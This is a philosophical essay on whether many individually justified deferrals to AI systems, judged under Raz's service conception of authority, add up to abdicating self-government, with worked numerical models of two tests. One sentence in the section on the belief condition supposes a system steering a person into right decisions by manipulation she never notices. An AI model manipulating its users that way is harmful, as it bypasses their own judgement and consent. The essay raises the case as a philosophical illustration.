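# Whether justified deferrals to AI can add up to giving up self-government

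## Authority as a service, and the question of adding deferrals up

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the service conception of authority, a theory of when one party may rightly direct another. Its main claim is that an authority earns its standing by helping the people under it do what they already have reason to do. Raz and most of his critics had governments and laws in mind, but the theory applies wherever someone else's judgement on a matter is better than a person's own, and AI systems now seem to meet that condition on many matters. A person might have sound reasons to let such a system decide how she invests, later which treatment she takes, and later still how she votes. A town might do the same with its road repairs and then its budget. A series of such steps, each taken for a good reason, might end with a person or a public that no longer governs itself, and it is unclear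 whether a theory that justifies authority one matter at a time can account for that loss.

### Raz's problem and his answer

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. Obedience, in the sense that troubles philosophers, means doing something because one is told to, as when a driver slows down because the law requires it rather than because the road is icy. The philosophical anarchist Robert Paul Wolff concluded in 1970 that nobody may obey in this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), Wolff held that a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment, and that she breaches this duty if she complies with a command regardless of its merits. The question of whether justified deferrals add up therefore doesn't arise for Wolff, because he thinks even a single deferral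 is wrong.

Raz's reply combines four ideas. The regulation of medicines, from which he took an example himself, illustrates each of them.

The central idea is the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, a drug regulator has authority over a patient, in the normal case, if she would probably act more in line with her reasons by treating its rulings as binding than by working from those reasons herself. Her reasons include staying alive and not wasting money on an ineffective pill. They do not include the ruling itself, because then any order would justify itself. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, describes the thesis as comparing procedures across whole ranges of cases, so a single mistaken ruling does not end the regulator's authority.

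Under the dependence thesis, a regulator should base its directives on reasons that already apply to patients and that bear on what they are about to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, takes this to require that the authority itself try to assess and weigh those reasons. A regulator that bans a cheap drug to protect the sales of an expensive one fails this requirement, even if the cheap drug happens to be dangerous.

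Pre-emption is Raz's account of how a legitimate directive affects the patient's own reasoning. Raz holds that the ban gives her a reason to comply and a second reason not to act on certain considerations against complying, so it is not simply one more consideration to weigh, however heavily. As Quigley notes, she may still think about the excluded considerations as long as she does not act on them. The exclusion also has limits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction excludes an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but it may not exclude her objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

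Finally, the independence condition excludes matters on which deciding for oneself is worth more than deciding well. On Kirby's account, its chief purpose is to make room for autonomy, by which Raz means people's capacity to shape part of their own moral world through their projects, commitments and relationships. A patient is no less autonomous because a reference table sets her dose of blood thinner, but a matchmaker would not gain the authority to choose her husband merely by having a better record than hers. Autonomy in this sense is one value among others and can be outweighed, so the condition requires a comparison on each matter and does not put any matter permanently beyond authority.

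### Piecemeal legitimacy

The results of these comparisons vary from person to person. Raz's example, which Quigley retells, is a pharmacologist who must decide whether to take an illegal drug for a rare condition. She knows more about drugs than the law reflects, so she does better to rely on her own judgment on that question. She should defer like everyone else on subjects outside her expertise, and her neighbour, who knows nothing about pharmacology, should defer on drugs too. The drug law therefore has authority over her neighbour but not over her.

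States claim much more authority than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Raz the view that a state claims its laws pre-empt every reason its citizens have, unless the laws themselves provide otherwise. On his theory, a state actually has authority only over some people on some matters. The theory gives a separate yes or no for each person on each matter, but no answer for all of a person's matters taken together, which is where a loss of self-government would show.

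Quigley doubts that the cells have clear edges. He imagines a pandemic in which the government has reasonably divided its territory into districts and restricted travel between them. A man lives near a district boundary, and someone he loves is ill and without proper care a few streets away, on the other side. He is no expert on travel restrictions, yet he can see that the rule gives the wrong result in his case. Particular information of this kind can turn up anywhere, so nobody can specify in advance the matters on which the law has authority over him. If he must work out case by case whether it does, he has to do the deliberating that pre-emption was meant to spare him. Quigley would keep the rest of Raz's theory but replace the exclusion of reasons with a trained habit of obedience that certain warning signs can interrupt. He accepts that such a habit has no particular domain that anyone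 could specify, which makes deferrals hard to count and therefore hard to add up.

All of this applies whether an AI system commands people or only advises them, because the conditions compare two ways of reaching a decision, and a person can let advice settle a matter as completely as an order would. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) distinguishes authorities that supply reasons for belief from those that supply reasons for action, then applies the service conception to AI in government.

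### Deferral, delegation and abdication

A person defers when she lets another's judgement settle a decision she could have made herself. She can do this once, without any arrangement, for example by taking a turn a navigation app suggests.

Delegation is a standing arrangement in which one person gives another the power to decide a class of matters, usually on set terms, and can take that power back. A client who lets a broker trade on her account has delegated, even in a month when the broker makes no trades. The value of her right to take the power back depends on whether she could use it. If she has forgotten how to read a statement, she can still dismiss her broker, but she will probably have to hire another rather than manage the account herself.

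Abdication here means a state that a person or a public ends up in, where so much has passed to others that they no longer direct their own affairs by their own judgement. Unlike a king's abdication, it doesn't require a signed document, and it may not happen on any particular date.

Older political theory bars people from giving everything away, but that rule fits this case badly. Locke based political authority on consent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records his view that consent cannot empower anyone to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" those who give it. This rules out a contract of slavery, but not obviously a hundred modest permissions, none of which comes close to enslaving the person who grants it.

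Raz came closer in 1979, in a passage Kirby quotes, when he wrote that reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgement of what to do, all things considered. Kirby found no argument for this principle in Raz's work and no later restatement of it. The principle is also weaker than it sounds, because someone who has concluded, all things considered, that an AI system is her best guide on every matter seems to be acting on her own judgement each time she follows it.

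### A hundred decisions

Suppose that a person faces 100 kinds of decision, spread over money, health, work, friendship and voting. Within each kind, she is right 70 per cent of the time on her own and would be right 90 per cent of the time if she followed an AI system. Unlike the pharmacologist, she has no field in which she would do as well without it. A decision is "right" if her own reasons favour it. As Kirby explains, Raz treats those reasons as matters of fact that don't depend on what she believes about them. Suppose also that the system bases its answers on her reasons, uninfluenced by its maker's sales targets, and so satisfies the dependence thesis.

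If each kind of decision comes up once, she can expect 70 right answers on her own and 90 if she defers to the system on all of them. Each kind she hands over adds a fifth of a right answer to the expected total, whether it is the first or the hundredth. Someone who looked only at that total would never find a reason to stop handing over decisions.

She also can't get most of the gain by consulting the system and then making up her own mind. Suppose every decision has two options, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. The two will then disagree on 34 decisions in 100, and the system will be right on 27 of those and she on 7. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she is back at 70. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, with no special insight into which half, she reaches 80. This arithmetic is a good part of the case for pre-emption, since weighing the decision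 herself brings her own errors back in. She could beat 90 only if she had some sign of which seven disagreements she was right about. People sometimes do have such a sign, as with Quigley's man at the district boundary.

The 90 per cent is a generous assumption. Raz requires that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise, in the passage Kirby cites, their belief in it is haphazard. Placani (2021) argues that there are good reasons to doubt whether this requirement is feasible. The doubt is stronger for some decisions than others, since people can check each year how their savings have done but have no similar measure for ending a friendship or casting a vote. The example still assumes that people have this knowledge, because the interesting possibility is that something goes wrong even when the system is as good as they think it is.

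It also assumes that every kind of decision passes the independence condition when she considers it by itself, which means that on each matter, deciding for herself is worth less to her than the 20 percentage points she gains. This is easy to believe for an electricity tariff but not for friendship. Readers may exclude friendship and voting, and the system would still settle the great majority of her decisions.

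Now put a town council in the same position. It too has 100 kinds of decision to make, from road repairs to library hours to the annual budget, and deferring would raise the share it gets right from 70 per cent to 90. But the council is not running its own life. The residents lent it its powers and can take them back at an election, though that will do them little good if every candidate would follow the same system. Rondel, in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that democratic decisions bind people partly because of the morality of the procedure that produced them, and that the service conception has no room for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anna Stilz's related view that people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgements and priorities. It is not clear that the council's reliance on the system would go against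 that interest. A system that met the dependence thesis would take the residents' priorities into account, at least where those priorities are among their reasons, but it would replace their judgement about how to act on them.

### The puzzle

Once the person has handed over all 100 kinds of decision, her position looks like this:

1. Each deferral was justified.
2. She did nothing else.
3. The result is abdication.
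4. Abdication is not justified.

Each line is plausible on its own. They conflict only under the unstated assumption that a whole made up entirely of justified acts is itself justified, which logic does not guarantee. For example, any one passenger may board a ferry with room for a hundred, but it does not follow that two hundred may. The crew could use a one-at-a-time test and ask whether each passenger might board if he were the only one, in which case everybody passes. With a cumulative test, they would ask whether he may board given the number already on deck, and the hundred-and-first passenger would fail.

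The choice between the tests is easy for ferries because their capacity is known, but nobody has worked out how many decisions a person can give away and still govern herself. The loss of self-government may be an aggregate harm, one that is present in the total but absent or negligible in each deferral.

Political philosophers have discussed the reverse of this problem. Christopher Wellman, in an argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that the state depends on the obedience of citizens in general, but that one citizen's obedience typically has no discernible effect on whether the state can do its work. Some philosophers conclude that people can have a duty to play their part in an urgent joint effort even if their own part changes nothing. If they are right about shared goods, a person might likewise have reason to refuse a deferral that would do no harm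 by itself. But extending the conclusion to deferrals needs an argument, because the negligible acts would then all belong to one person, who could simply count them.

Some people think that a series of justified deferrals must be justified as a whole. They argue that if each deferral helped a person do what she had reason to do, then all of them together did too. On this view, even if she has abdicated, she was justified in doing so, and "abdication" is too harsh a word for deferring in a way that makes her right more often. Some would also deny that she has abdicated at all, citing Raz's remark that a person who follows an authority remains self-reliant.

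One can instead qualify the claim that each deferral was justified. Each was justified when judged as if it were the only one, but the later deferrals were not justified once the earlier ones were in place. Defenders of this reading think the service conception can take the total amount of deferral into account. They can point to Raz's remark about "too many of our decisions", which suggests that legitimacy need not be judged one decision at a time.

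Each of the council's deferrals may have been justified as a service, in that it led to better decisions for the town. But if there is a separate test for whether a public still governs itself, even a hundred deferrals justified in this way don't settle whether the town passes it.

The remaining claim, that she did nothing else, is true of her, but her neighbours were doing the same thing. Suppose the harm is something the town as a whole loses when most of its residents take their opinions and votes from one system. A complete list of her own deferrals would then omit most of the acts that caused the harm, and she could apply either test to each deferral on it without finding anything wrong.

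## The view that justified deferrals make a justified total

Someone who agrees that each of the hundred deferrals was justified can accept the result, and can draw most of the argument for doing so from Raz's writings.

### What judgement is for

In a passage Kirby quotes, Raz described authority as "simply one device, one method" by which people reach the goal of their capacity for rational action, which is to act as their reasons require. If the capacity to judge gets its value from serving that goal, a person who judges less but reaches the goal more often has lost nothing that matters. Likewise, a walker who carries a compass to find a mountain hut is no worse off if a guide gets her there more reliably.

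Raz also held that deference leaves a person's self-reliance intact, because she uses her own judgement to decide whom to follow. He compared this with the use of alarm clocks and speed limiters. A driver who fits a limiter to her car can't speed even when she wants to. The limiter constrains her more firmly than most authorities do, yet it would be odd to say that it governs her, because she chose it knowing what it would do. This reasoning applies however many other devices she already uses.

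In the example of the hundred decisions, full deferral therefore brings 20 more right decisions and no loss. The defender can even accept that deferring brings some loss. Let *g* be what the person gains by deferring on a given matter, and *l* what deciding it herself is worth to her. The example assumes that every matter passes the independence condition, so *g* is greater than *l* each time, and the total gain over the hundred decisions is greater than the total loss.

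The addition works only if *l* for each matter stays the same as she hands over others. Suppose choosing where to live is worth 5 points to someone who also makes all her other decisions, and 50 points to someone who makes no others. A gain of 20 points would then justify deferring on that choice if it were the only one she handed over, but not if she had already handed over all the rest. The defender answers that making her own decisions is only a means, and that a means doesn't become more valuable because she uses it less.

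That answer covers only part of what Raz meant by autonomy. Kirby points out that Raz used the word in two senses. His 1979 principle, that a person must act on her own judgement all things considered, is compatible with full deferral. Elsewhere he used it to mean shaping one's own life, which he counted as an aspect of the good life. Shaping one's life has value beyond reaching right answers, and that value could easily depend on how much of it a person still does. Raz's advice was also more cautious than the defender's, since he wrote that a wise person abides by another's authority "in certain matters".

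### Wolff's alternative

Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, rejected the starting point. He thought an autonomous person never does something merely because she is told to, though she may do it if she has reasons of her own.

On this view, a patient may take the AI system's recommended dose if she has seen for herself that it is right. In the 34 cases out of 100 where she and the system disagree, she hasn't seen this. If the system's reasons don't persuade her, she must follow her own judgment, and she again makes 70 right decisions. Wolff could accept 20 fewer right decisions because he regarded autonomy as a duty, not as a way of being right more often.

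If Wolff is right, the hundredth deferral is wrong for the same reason as the first, and a hundred deferrals differ from one only in degree. But then he has trouble explaining what is special about the person who has handed over everything. Wolff thought that people "frequently forfeit their autonomy", mostly because tradition or bureaucracy leads them to accept their rulers' claims without thinking. That description doesn't fit someone who considered each of her hundred deferrals and had good grounds for it. Yet by his principle she has forfeited her autonomy too, as has anyone who has once taken a doctor's word for something.

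Gur (2024) takes a more moderate position in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, which compares Raz and Wolff directly. Gur observes that Raz argued that authority is compatible with autonomy, without denying the moral standing Wolff gave autonomy. In Gur's view, even if this argument succeeds, the conflict remains, and one aspect of a person's autonomy gives way to another. Presumably she gives up her direct judgement of the matter but keeps her choice of whom to follow.

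Gur's conclusion is more awkward for the defender than Wolff's, which she can dismiss by pointing to alarm clocks. If Gur is right, even a justified deferral involves some loss, and a person who defers on everything has suffered that loss a hundred times. The total may still be worth it, but the defender now has to show that it is. Gur also connects the problem with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's remark that the most far-reaching consequence of submitting to authority is that the sense of responsibility disappears. One deferral would hardly weaken a person's sense of responsibility, but a hundred might erode it. However, Milgram was writing about submission, and it is not obvious that choosing to follow advice has the same effect.

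### Is one decision enough?

A critic may say that a person who defers to AI on everything decides too little to count as self-governing. The person used to make a hundred kinds of decision and now makes only one, which is to keep following the system.

Raz's distinction between conforming and complying with a reason, which Kirby sets out, makes the complaint more precise. Someone conforms with a reason by doing what it favours, and complies with it if she does so because she understands the reason and is moved by it. On her own, the person conformed in 70 cases out of 100 and, unless her right answers were luck, complied in about as many. Under full deferral she conforms in 90 but may comply in none, because she no longer works out what the underlying reasons are. The claim that she has lost nothing therefore depends on counting only conformity.

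A defender of this view will reply that someone who defers to AI a hundred times has made a hundred decisions, each based on evidence of how well the system does on that kind of question, and can reopen any of them. The defender will add that a patient who takes the right dose is no worse off for not understanding the pharmacology.

This seems right about doses and electricity tariffs. It is less convincing about an apology to a friend, because understanding what one is sorry for is part of apologising. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, forthcoming in *Ergo*, describes a parallel objection to taking moral beliefs on someone else's word, which is that people have a duty to form such beliefs themselves and so to bear responsibility for acting on them. The defender could use the independence condition to set moral questions aside, but she would then be defending fewer than the hundred deferrals.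 Even on the remaining matters, the person who once had views about drugs and investments now has views about the system's record on them.

### The promise to be a slave

Raz says that a promise to be someone's slave does not bind, so he accepts that at least one way of handing over everything fails. The question is whether a hundred separate deferrals with the same result also fail.

The defender can point to real differences between the slave and the person who defers to AI. A slave must obey the master's orders whatever their purpose, whereas the system has authority on each matter only while it serves the person's own reasons, and she may withdraw when it stops. Unlike the slave, she also hasn't promised anything. As Kirby explains, Raz thought that consent normally cannot make up for an authority's failure to meet his conditions, and that it adds next to nothing when the authority meets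 them. The slave's promise may therefore fail because promises don't create authority, rather than because the transfer is total.

This reply has the uncomfortable consequence that a master could have authority over the slave without the promise. He would have it if he were wise, well-meaning and a better judge than the slave on every matter, and if each matter also passed the independence condition.

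Raz's explanation of why promises bind makes this view harder to defend. According to Kirby, Raz derived the value of promising from "the value of enhancing control over one's life". A promise to be a slave gives up that control, which would explain why it has no force. If control over one's life is valuable enough to void that promise, it is also valuable when a person loses it in a hundred steps.

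The freedom to withdraw may also shrink as a person keeps deferring. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, warns that a specialist who always defers may become a passive conduit for the system's decisions and lose the skill to check them. The defender can count this loss in the total. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the system becomes unavailable, and that by then the person is so out of practice that she is right only 60 per cent of the time on her own. She can expect 88.5 right decisions out of 100, compared with 89 if she had kept her skill and 70 if she had never deferred.

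On those figures she should still hand over everything. But the sum counts her resulting inability to manage alone only through the errors she might make if she had to. People who object to slavery under a kind and competent master usually aren't objecting to his mistakes. Someone who shares their objection has reason to care about her ability to take decisions back, even if she never uses it. The defender has to say either that this concern is mistaken or that it is one of the values she weighs on each matter, where a single deferral will rarely make much difference to it.

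### Whether she has to believe it

On Raz's account, a person who defers to an authority remains self-reliant because she uses her own judgement to choose it. Kirby asks whether she must therefore believe that the authority meets Raz's conditions. He calls this the reliable belief condition and divides it into two requirements, that she actually holds the belief and that a reasonable inquiry would confirm it.

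People can make the right decisions without meeting the condition. As Kirby notes, fear of punishment can make people conform to their reasons, and so can manipulation. A system could steer someone into 90 right decisions out of 100 by tricks she never noticed, and counting right decisions would not distinguish her from someone who knowingly chose the system. On Kirby's reading, a person who has the belief acts with the intention of conforming better to her reasons. Without it, following the authority is no longer an exercise of her own judgement.

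Kirby thinks Raz cannot keep the condition in every case. Raz wanted governments to be able to act on true beliefs about what makes a life good, even over citizens who reject those beliefs, and he described Nazis and religious extremists as people "we need a government to control". Such people will never believe the government meets the conditions. Kirby concludes that Raz must give up either the claim that authority is consistent with self-reliance or his account of government.

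Someone defending full deferral to AI has an easier choice, because she needs self-reliance and can do without Raz's account of government. But the belief condition makes her position more demanding than it first looked. Raz said the inquiry should suit the importance of the matter, and ten minutes is plenty for an electricity tariff. If the person spends ten minutes on each of the hundred kinds of decision, she will have settled who runs her life in less than 17 hours. Although each inquiry suits its own subject, she will never have made one that suits the importance of handing over all hundred. Because each check covers only one subject, a slight bias that runs through all the system's answers could go unnoticed in every check.

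She also can't hand over the judgement of whether the system deserves her deference. Raz allowed people to rely partly on testimony when they justify their beliefs, as everyone does. But if her testimony about the system comes from the system itself, her own judgement no longer picks the authority. The defender can reply that she may defer on all hundred kinds of decision as long as she keeps judging for herself whether the system still deserves it. This is a sensible reservation, and she loses none of the 20 extra right decisions by making it. But she must still be able to recognise a bad answer about drugs or budgets, and whether people keep checking for bad answers depends on how they actually supervise AI systems.

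### Deferring without surrender

Two proposals would let a person benefit from a better judge without setting her own reasons aside.

Lange writes about belief. The counterpart of Raz's pre-emption there is the rule that a reliable AI system's output should replace a user's own reasons for believing something. He argues that the known objections to this rule are stronger for AI systems than for human experts. A system with an excellent record can seem infallible, and its users may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Its output also lacks the signs of hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis in place of her own reasoning loses her grounds without getting new ones.

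Lange would have the user treat the output as one reason among others, to be weighed with her own. He turns this into a rule that lists when she should withhold or reconsider her deference:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

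Otherwise she defers.

In the example, weighing changes little. The system is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements and the person in the other seven, so someone who weighs the two opinions correctly and knows nothing else will side with the system every time. She should overrule it only when her grounds in that particular case would make her right more than nine times in ten, since that is how often the system is right. Suppose Lange's conditions lead her to overrule the system in seven of the disagreements, and she is right in four of them. She then makes 91 right decisions instead of 90, and the system still settles 93 of the hundred.

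Lange also expects experts to keep their skills, because they have to stay alert for the four listed conditions. This is doubtful for three of them. A person can learn that a system is working outside its proven area, that it has a record of bias, or that another authority disagrees, without knowing much about the subject. Only looking for reasons the system missed would exercise her own knowledge. Lange adds that few current systems meet the standard for deference, so for now his rule would leave many decisions with people. But it would leave fewer as systems improved, and the puzzle concerns systems that have met the standard.

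Under the other proposal, Quigley would replace pre-emption with an interruptible habit of obedience. He illustrates it with the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a cowboy who rides beside a herd on a familiar path and steps in only if the cattle take fright. Once something has made a person stop and think, she may consider any reason. Quigley suggests that, to allow for her own bias, she might then disobey only if she is more than, say, 75 per cent confident. If she knows only that she and the AI system disagree, her chance of being right is 7 in 34, or about 21 per cent, so she would keep following it.

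As long as nothing jolts her, a habit is a deeper form of deferral than the one Raz described because, on Quigley's account, it operates below awareness. A person who follows a directive because she accepts it as binding at least knows what she is doing. Quigley adds that people may train a habit deliberately, or it may simply develop through repetition. A habit that simply developed was never chosen, while alarm clocks and speed limiters were consistent with self-reliance because people chose to use them.

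Both proposals therefore leave the total nearly unchanged, if we measure it by who decides what. They could still leave a person better able to notice a failure and take decisions back, which matters to anyone who thinks this ability has value apart from the mistakes it prevents. But Quigley gives a reason to worry about how long the ability would last. Each time someone acts on a habit she trains it further, and he warns that a habit of obedience can become too entrenched. By her hundredth deferral, a person has already practiced deferring ninety-nine times, so she may find it harder to stop and think than she did at the start, even if the system's advantage over her is still 20 points.

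## The view that the service conception can count the total itself

Raz's theory assesses authority one matter at a time, but he also gave a reason to worry about the number of decisions we defer. In *The Problem of Authority*, he wrote that we are "not fully ourselves if too many of our decisions" fall to "agents, automata, or superiors". Deferring on the choice of a pension fund or a diet isn't by itself deferring on too many decisions, so someone who considers each matter alone will never come across this reason.

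The defender of full deferral had to assume that deciding a matter is worth the same to a person however many other matters she hands over. If so, nobody could defer on too many matters, only on the wrong ones, so Raz's wording counts against the assumption. Raz can still say that an alarm clock or a speed limiter leaves her self-reliance intact, because he had single devices in mind, not a life run by devices.

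His list also includes agents, such as accountants, and superiors, such as employers, so someone who takes orders all day at work may have less room to defer to an AI system than a retired person.

### What counts as one matter

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, works through Raz's conditions using a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The independence condition is easy to meet for a member who doesn't care about water toys, since she loses almost nothing by letting the board decide. The board may fail the condition for a member who does care and for whom having a say in the rule is an important exercise of her autonomy. The same rule can therefore bind one member and not another, depending on how much having a say matters to each.

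The example leaves open how broadly to define a matter, which could be inflatable slides, safety in the marina, or the affairs of the club. The choice of this unit of assessment can change the result. Raz's example of the pharmacologist shows that one can't simply choose a wide unit and go by the average, because the drug law has no authority over her on the drugs she knows best, however well it serves her on the rest.

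The pharmacologist's case involves removing a bad part from a good whole, so it doesn't help with too much deferral, in which every part is good but the whole is bad. If the person in the example treats each of her hundred kinds of decision as a separate matter, the AI system may have authority over her on all of them. But if she treats the running of her life as one matter, the system may have no authority over that.

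*The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) considers the common criticism that Raz's theory justifies too much. It argues that Raz did set substantive limits on authority, though "reluctantly and equivocally", contrary to Kenneth Einar Himma's claim that the theory has no room for them. A limit on the total would fit that pattern. Raz's remark implies that there is one, but he didn't say what it is or how to find it.

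### The two tests in numbers

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose the person makes a hundred kinds of decision and gains a fifth of a right answer, which we can call one unit, for each kind she hands over. Against these gains, suppose that handing over *k* kinds brings a total loss of *k*²/80 units.

The first deferral then gains her 1 unit and loses her 1/80 of a unit. Under the one-at-a-time test, she counts the loss as 1/80 each time, so she approves all hundred deferrals and puts the total loss at 1.25 units. The total loss is actually 100²/80, or 125 units, against a gain of 100, so she is 25 units worse off than if she had never deferred. In terms of right answers, she has gone from 70 to 90, but the 125-unit loss is worth 25 right answers, which leaves her with the equivalent of 65.

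Under the cumulative test, she counts what each deferral adds to the total loss, which is (2*k* − 1)/80 for deferral number *k*. The fortieth adds 79/80, slightly less than the one unit it brings, and the forty-first adds 81/80, so she stops at 40, having gained 40 units and lost 20. At 80 deferrals the total loss would equal the total gain, and beyond 80 she would have done better not to defer at all.

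The curve is an assumption not based on any measurement, and the two tests disagree only because it gets steeper. If every deferral caused the same loss, the tests would always agree. Both would approve all hundred deferrals if each caused a loss of 1/80 of a unit, and both would reject the first if each caused a loss of more than 1 unit.

When the loss comes at a threshold, the cumulative test can be right or wrong. Suppose that each kind of decision she hands over gains her one unit, and that her only loss is 50 units when she hands over the sixty-first. The test stops her at 60, which is right, because going on to 100 would leave her with 50 units instead of 60. But if the loss is only 30 units, stopping there is a mistake. The sixty-first deferral alone gains her 1 unit and loses her 30, but the last 40 together gain her 40 for the same loss. To avoid this mistake, she would have to compare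 whole sets of deferrals and not just consider the next one.

| Cost of *k* deferrals | One-at-a-time test allows | Net result | Cumulative test allows | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k*²/80 | 100 | −25 | 40 | +20 |
| *k*/80 | 100 | +98.75 | 100 | +98.75 |
| Nothing up to 60, then 50 | 100 | +50 | 60 | +60 |
| Nothing up to 60, then 30 | 100 | +70 | 60 | +60 |

The example also assumes she can tell where she is on the curve, unlike the self-torturer, an imagined patient who repeatedly accepts money for an imperceptible increase in pain.

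### What follows if the total counts

On this view, whether a person may defer on one matter depends on what she has deferred already. Suppose two neighbours are equally bad at choosing pension funds and use the same AI system, but one has handed over ten other kinds of decision and the other 40. With the curve above, the system can have authority about pensions over the first neighbour but not over the second. Raz already accepts that authority varies from person to person, and his pharmacologist is exempt from the drug law's authority because she knows about drugs. But the second neighbour's exemption comes from her earlier deferrals on unrelated matters, such as holidays and electricity tariffs.

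It is also hard to say which deferral is at fault once there are too many. Someone who has made all hundred deferrals would save 199/80, or almost 2.5 units, by taking any one of them back, and would lose only 1, so each deferral fails when she judges it against the other 99. Yet she shouldn't take them all back, because she would then have nothing when she could have had 20 units. The fault is in the set as a whole, and she can correct it by taking back any 60 deferrals.

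The order of the steps matters when some deferrals are worth more than others. Suppose 40 of the hundred kinds of decision bring 2 units each and the other 60 bring 1. If the valuable ones come up first, she hands over all 40, gains 80 units, loses 20 and stops with 60. If the lesser ones come up first, she hands over 40 of those and then all 40 valuable ones, because each of these still brings more than it adds to the loss. Her 80 deferrals gain her 120 units and lose her 80, which leaves 40. Every step passed the cumulative test, but she ends up with less than in the first case and keeps only 20 kinds of decision instead of 60.

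She could repair this by taking back the 40 lesser matters, but only if she can still decide them as well as she once did, which is doubtful if her skills have faded as Lange fears. So a person who applies the cumulative test faithfully may still have to plan ahead, or at least leave room for more important deferrals.

When the gains are equal, any 40 of the hundred will do, and the service conception favours none of the more than 10²⁸ possible selections. Raz might not mind, since choosing which parts of one's life to run is a good example of shaping it. But the result is awkward for his view that consent adds next to nothing when an authority meets his conditions. If the system has authority over her on pensions only because she put pensions among her 40, then that authority depends largely on her choice.

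### What she loses

So far the loss has been only a number. Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, helps explain what is lost. He starts from Raz's image of a person as part-author of her life story and not merely its passive protagonist. Enoch stresses the word "part", because circumstances beyond anyone's control shape every life. He adds that autonomy comes in degrees and that people can have it over a whole life or over a single choice, such as a career decision. A decision might therefore matter little to someone as a single choice and still contribute to her authorship of her whole life.

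Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say, and non-alienation is living in line with one's deep commitments. He imagines keeping to a diet for reasons he cares about deeply, then giving in to a dessert. Nobody forces him, so he has sovereignty, but he has acted against his own commitments. If his son takes the dessert away, the evening fits those commitments better, but he no longer has the final say.

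A good AI system does some of what the son does. It makes more of the person's decisions fit her commitments, as long as those commitments roughly match her reasons. Unlike the son, it lets her overrule it whenever she likes. She seems to have gained in non-alienation without losing sovereignty, and it is hard to see what she could complain about.

Enoch found the same difficulty with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. In his example, a man who keeps kosher but has a weakness for bacon eats at a cafeteria whose owner puts the bacon out of his line of sight. He can still take it, and his lunch fits his commitments. But Enoch thinks the man falls short of full autonomy, which requires a link between the two values. His lunch should fit his commitments because the choice was his, and here a good explanation of the fit has to mention the owner. Enoch compares the case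 to archery, where a skilled archer who hits the target by luck has not achieved what she would have by hitting it through skill.

If this applies to deferral, the person loses something even when the system makes no mistakes and she never needs to take a decision back. The system's skill mostly explains why her savings suit her plans. Her choice of the system is also part of the explanation, and Enoch accepts that a person can choose a savings plan autonomously by taking expert advice and then making her own decision based partly on it. This seems enough after one deferral, but after a hundred, her trust in the system is the only part of her judgement that appears in any of the explanations.

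This shows what might be lost, but not that the loss grows faster than the number of deferrals. An example from Enoch doesn't show this either. He describes someone who raises the subject of holidays only after a good dinner, when his partner is more likely to give way, and he asks doubtful readers to imagine a relationship in which almost every interaction is like that. Such a relationship is certainly worse than one such dinner. But Enoch uses it to bring out a flaw that he thinks the single dinner already has, and that kind of flaw might grow only in proportion to the number of interactions.

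The idea of authorship offers a better argument that each further deferral takes away more than the last. An author fits the parts of a story together. Someone who decides both where to live and what work to do can make each decision with the other in mind. If she hands over one, she can still adapt the other to it, but if she hands over both, she no longer does any of the fitting, even if the system does it very well. She therefore loses something by handing over both that she would not lose by handing over either one alone.

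The curve in the example has this form. Each deferral adds 1/80 of a unit, and each pair of matters that she has handed over adds 1/40, so the total for *k* deferrals is *k*²/80. A hundred deferrals make 4,950 pairs, which account for 123.75 of the 125 units. Someone who uses the one-at-a-time test leaves out every pair, because she judges each deferral as if it were the only one.

In practice, giving away both decisions in a pair would be a greater loss for some pairs than for others. The choice of an electricity tariff has little to do with the choice of a dentist, whereas decisions about housing, work and family are closely connected. Someone who accounted for this would try to keep at least one decision from each closely connected pair, which would help her choose which 40 to give away. She might also find that she could safely give away many more than 40, if most of them had as little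 to do with each other as the choices of tariff and dentist.

All of this depends on sovereignty having value. In a footnote, Enoch reports that Valdman argued in 2010 that something very like sovereignty has none, and says that he disagrees. Enoch asks in *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022) whether one of his two values is more basic than the other, and he thinks that dropping either would lose part of what people mean by authorship. If Valdman is right, only non-alienation is left. A good system improves that with each deferral, so the person should hand over all hundred decisions. This disagreement matters more to the puzzle than the exact shape of the curve, because without sovereignty there may be no loss for the curve to describe.

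### Values that resist comparison

The sums above measure right answers and authorship on one scale. Raz considered the objection that a person may be unable to compare the importance of deciding for herself with that of conforming to reason. He replied that the objection wrongly assumes the two concerns are unrelated. Placani finds this reply insufficient because related values can still be impossible to compare. Raz also conceded that the two concerns may often be incommensurate, and that "whether one is then subject to authority is undetermined", a result he called uncomfortable. Placani concludes that people in this position can't know whether the independence condition holds, although Raz requires that they be able to know this.

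This affects the total more than it affects a single matter. Suppose *k* deferrals have no exact cost, but every reasonable weighing puts it between *k*²/160 and *k*²/40. The person should stop at 80 on the most lenient weighing and at 20 on the strictest. The first 20 deferrals are then acceptable and the last 20 are mistakes on any weighing. For the 60 in between, it is indeterminate whether the system has authority over her. Someone using the one-at-a-time test would not notice the problem, because a single deferral costs at most 1/40 of a unit and easily passes on every weighing.

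Defenders of the cumulative reading can accept this. They have to give up the exact stopping point, which was only an illustration, but they can still say that a person who hands over everything has gone too far. They can't, however, give her a reason to stop at one place in the middle range rather than another.

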